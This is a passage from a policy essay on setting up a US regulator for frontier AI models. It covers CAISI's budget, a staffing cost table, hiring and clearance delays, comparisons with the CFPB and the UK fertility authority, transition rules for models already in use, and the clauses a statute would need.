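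If those premises hold, a government may avoid some bad rules by waiting to write the detailed ones, but it may be too late if it also waits to build capacity. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" because it can change a definition faster than a legislature can.

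For now, they would protect whistleblowers, establish CAISI in law and give it more money, recruit more experts than current rules require, and make developers report to the government. Reporting would take little effort. They estimate that under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the proposal went no further after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

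The events of June support *Radical Optionality*'s case for capacity, because an office with its own testers could have compared Fable 5 with its rivals before Commerce acted. The case for waiting is weaker, because the need already looks clear, at least for hacking. The paper appeared 13 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it acknowledges that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done significant harm.

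Winter and Bullock also note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue against overriding state AI laws too early, since a mistake would be hard to reverse. But it is also a reason not to plan on two federal laws, one now for capacity and another later for powers, because Congress might never pass the second or might pass it in a panic.

A single statute could do both by using a device Winter and Bullock recommend, a conditional rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress would fund the body immediately and write the permission requirement into the same law with a later starting date. The compulsory evaluations OpenAI proposes would also start later, once CAISI was ready, but an underfunded CAISI might never be ready. A fixed date is better, with one postponement of up to six months allowed if the regulator publicly explains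 to Congress why it isn't ready.

### Staff, money and secure rooms

ABC News reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees that year, but many promote AI or work on other parts of the AI Act. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

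None of these bodies licenses users, so a regulator of access would need more staff, and different kinds of staff. The example below assumes 30 model reviews a year, as in the earlier calculation for five developers. Four teams of 12 engineers could each finish one review a month, and another 12 engineers would write new tests. For each review, a team would run 50 tests 100 times each, at $85 a run, which is what a long simulated attack cost with one of Anthropic's models.

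| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 60 engineers at $1 million | $60 million |
| Other staff | 100 case officers, inspectors, lawyers and managers at $200,000 | $20 million |
| Test runs | 30 models, 5,000 runs each, $85 per run | $13 million |
| Secure premises and classified computing | Rent, guards and equipment | $15 million |
| Outside evaluators | 30 reviews at $300,000 | $9 million |
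| **Total** | | **$117 million** |

That is nearly 12 times CAISI's budget and about an eleventh of FINRA's, which Thomas puts at $1.3 billion. A levy of about 0.04% on the $300 billion of computing assumed earlier would cover it. Pay affects the total more than anything else in the table. If the engineers accepted $250,000, the total would fall to $72 million, slightly less than the British institute spends. The test runs account for only 11%, which fits the Institute for Security and Technology's view that scarce experts and classified computing are bigger constraints than raw computing power.

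Even a well-funded regulator would need time to hire staff with security clearances. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, and a Top Secret clearance took around eight months on average in 2025. A regulator that started recruiting on the day its law was signed might have few cleared testers of its own for most of a year. It could borrow staff who already hold clearances from the Energy Department's laboratories. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, but this would work only if the experts were cleared beforehand.

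The regulator also needs a lawful way to receive other agencies' secrets. The institute thinks arranging this may be much harder than gathering the intelligence. Congress should therefore fund recruitment and secure rooms before it settles every detail of the regulator's powers.

### How long does it take to open?

Congress created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis. President Obama signed the law on 21 July 2010, and a year later the bureau took over powers and staff from existing agencies. But it had no director, because Republican senators had vowed to block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. Without a director, it could supervise banks but could not use its new powers over other lenders, such as payday loan companies. Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director in January 2012 while the Senate was on a break. The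 Supreme Court later held that three other appointments made the same day were invalid, and the Senate did not confirm Cordray until July 2013.

Britain's fertility authority opened faster than the CFPB. Parliament passed its law on 1 November 1990, and clinics needed a licence from 1 August 1991. Unlike the CFPB, it could build on the work of a voluntary licensing body, set up in 1985 by the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, that had already inspected clinics and written guidelines. That body is the best precedent for starting with a temporary one, although six years of voluntary licensing would be far too long for AI.

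Writing rules can take longer than making appointments. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that by June 2026 officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. It expects a similar dispute over what counts as a "critical safety incident" in AI.

| Regulator or rule | Law passed | In operation | Time taken |
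|---|---|---|---|
| UK fertility licences | November 1990 | August 1991 | 9 months |
| CFPB supervision of banks | July 2010 | July 2011 | 12 months |
| CFPB supervision of other lenders | July 2010 | January 2012 | 18 months |
| CFPB's main mortgage rules | July 2010 | January 2014 | 42 months |
| US reports of cyberattacks | March 2022 | Not by June 2026 | Over 4 years |

Even nine months is a long time in AI. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were less than five months apart. If five developers each release a model every two months, about 22 models will appear in nine months and 45 in 18 months.

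Congress could shorten the wait by writing the first criteria into the statute, so that the regulator has something to apply before it finishes its own rules. Later changes could follow FINRA's practice, which Thomas describes. Minor changes take effect on publication, and for the next 60 days the public can comment on them and the SEC can reverse them. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble ones already approved and involve no significant gain in ability. If a third of releases qualified, the example regulator would do 20 full reviews a year instead of 30.

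The first appointments need their own rule. Thomas would have the statute name the first independent members of his private board, or set up a committee to choose them. Under *Buckley v. Valeo*, Congress could not name the members of a federal commission, but it could specify which powers an acting official holds until enough members take office. The CFPB's law left those powers open to dispute.

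### Models already in use

People will already be using dangerous models when the law takes effect. Switching off all of these models until the regulator had reviewed them would repeat the June shutdown on a larger scale, but permanently exempting them would reward developers that rushed to release models before the deadline.

A better rule would give each existing hosted model a temporary permission, provided that its developer registered it within 30 days and sent the regulator its test results. The regulator would review the most capable models first. The four teams in the example can finish 48 reviews a year and need 30 for new models, so if there were 15 existing models, they could review them all in ten months. Three teams would have only six reviews a year left over and would need two and a half years. Weights that are already public would need only an entry in the register.

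Users that a company has already approved, such as a hospital, should also keep their access for six months while they apply to the regulator. Ten case officers, each deciding one application a week, would take 20 weeks to decide the applications of 200 existing users. Meanwhile, new applicants would have to wait or go through the company's own process, so the regulator should recruit more than ten officers at first.

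The starting dates can also differ according to how much harm a mistake could do:

1. **On signature:** developers must report dangerous capabilities and serious incidents, and the money becomes available.
2. **After three months:** nobody may publish the weights of a model that has shown a dangerous capability until the government has tested it and given permission.
3. **After 12 months:** new hosted models above the lowest tier need permission, and so do new users of restricted models.
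4. **After about two years:** the last temporary permissions for older models end.

The rules on publishing dangerous models would come early because publication is irreversible. Few American developers would want to publish such a model, so CAISI could handle the work until the regulator opened.

Someone must also be able to stop a hosted model during the first year. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan because they thought the government was already misusing such powers against Anthropic. Their concern is a good reason to make an interim power narrow. But without an interim power, officials could still use export controls, with few duties to explain themselves.

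The statute could therefore give one named official the power to suspend a model or a group of users for up to 30 days, with written reasons and a quick court hearing. It could also forbid using export controls for the same purpose. The power would pass to the regulator once it had enough members to act. State laws should also stay in force until then. Otherwise, the Institute for Security and Technology warns, there could be a period with no working rules at the state or federal level.

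### What the statute must contain

Some of these clauses could be added later by amendment, but a regulator that started work without them would have to improvise in its first difficult case.

| Clause | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which models it covers, with a threshold the regulator can raise or lower as tests improve |
| Reporting | What developers must report, how soon, and whether it includes models used only internally |
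| Powers | Who decides on release, publication of weights and individual users, and the power to attach conditions |
| Acceptable risk | The total yearly chance of catastrophe that all approvals together may create |
| Members | Appointment, terms, removal, conflicts of interest, and who acts before the first members arrive |
| Money | A levy with a minimum and a maximum rate, and a grant for the first two years |
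| Staff | Pay outside the civil service scale, fast hiring, clearances and a waiting period before joining a developer |
| Access for testers | A version of each model without its safeguards, supplied at the developer's expense |
| Deadlines | Time limits for each decision, and what happens to hosted and open-weight models if the regulator misses one |
| Reasons and appeals | Public, company and classified reasons, with ordinary court review for developers and users |
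| Emergencies | Who may suspend access, on what evidence and for how long |
| Government use | A register of restricted models that agencies use, open to inspectors with clearance |
| Transition | Existing models and users, state laws, and the date from which permission is necessary |
| Court defeats | Which powers lapse if a court removes the members' protection from dismissal |
| Expiry | A date on which the power to refuse ends unless Congress renews it |

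The Washington Examiner article suggested giving a compulsory self-regulatory scheme five years to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories. Spending a year on opening would leave four years of decisions to judge.

Congress may be able to agree on only part of the list. The House Science Committee has approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Money, hiring powers and a duty to report would be useful even on their own, because any later regulator would need the staff and the information.
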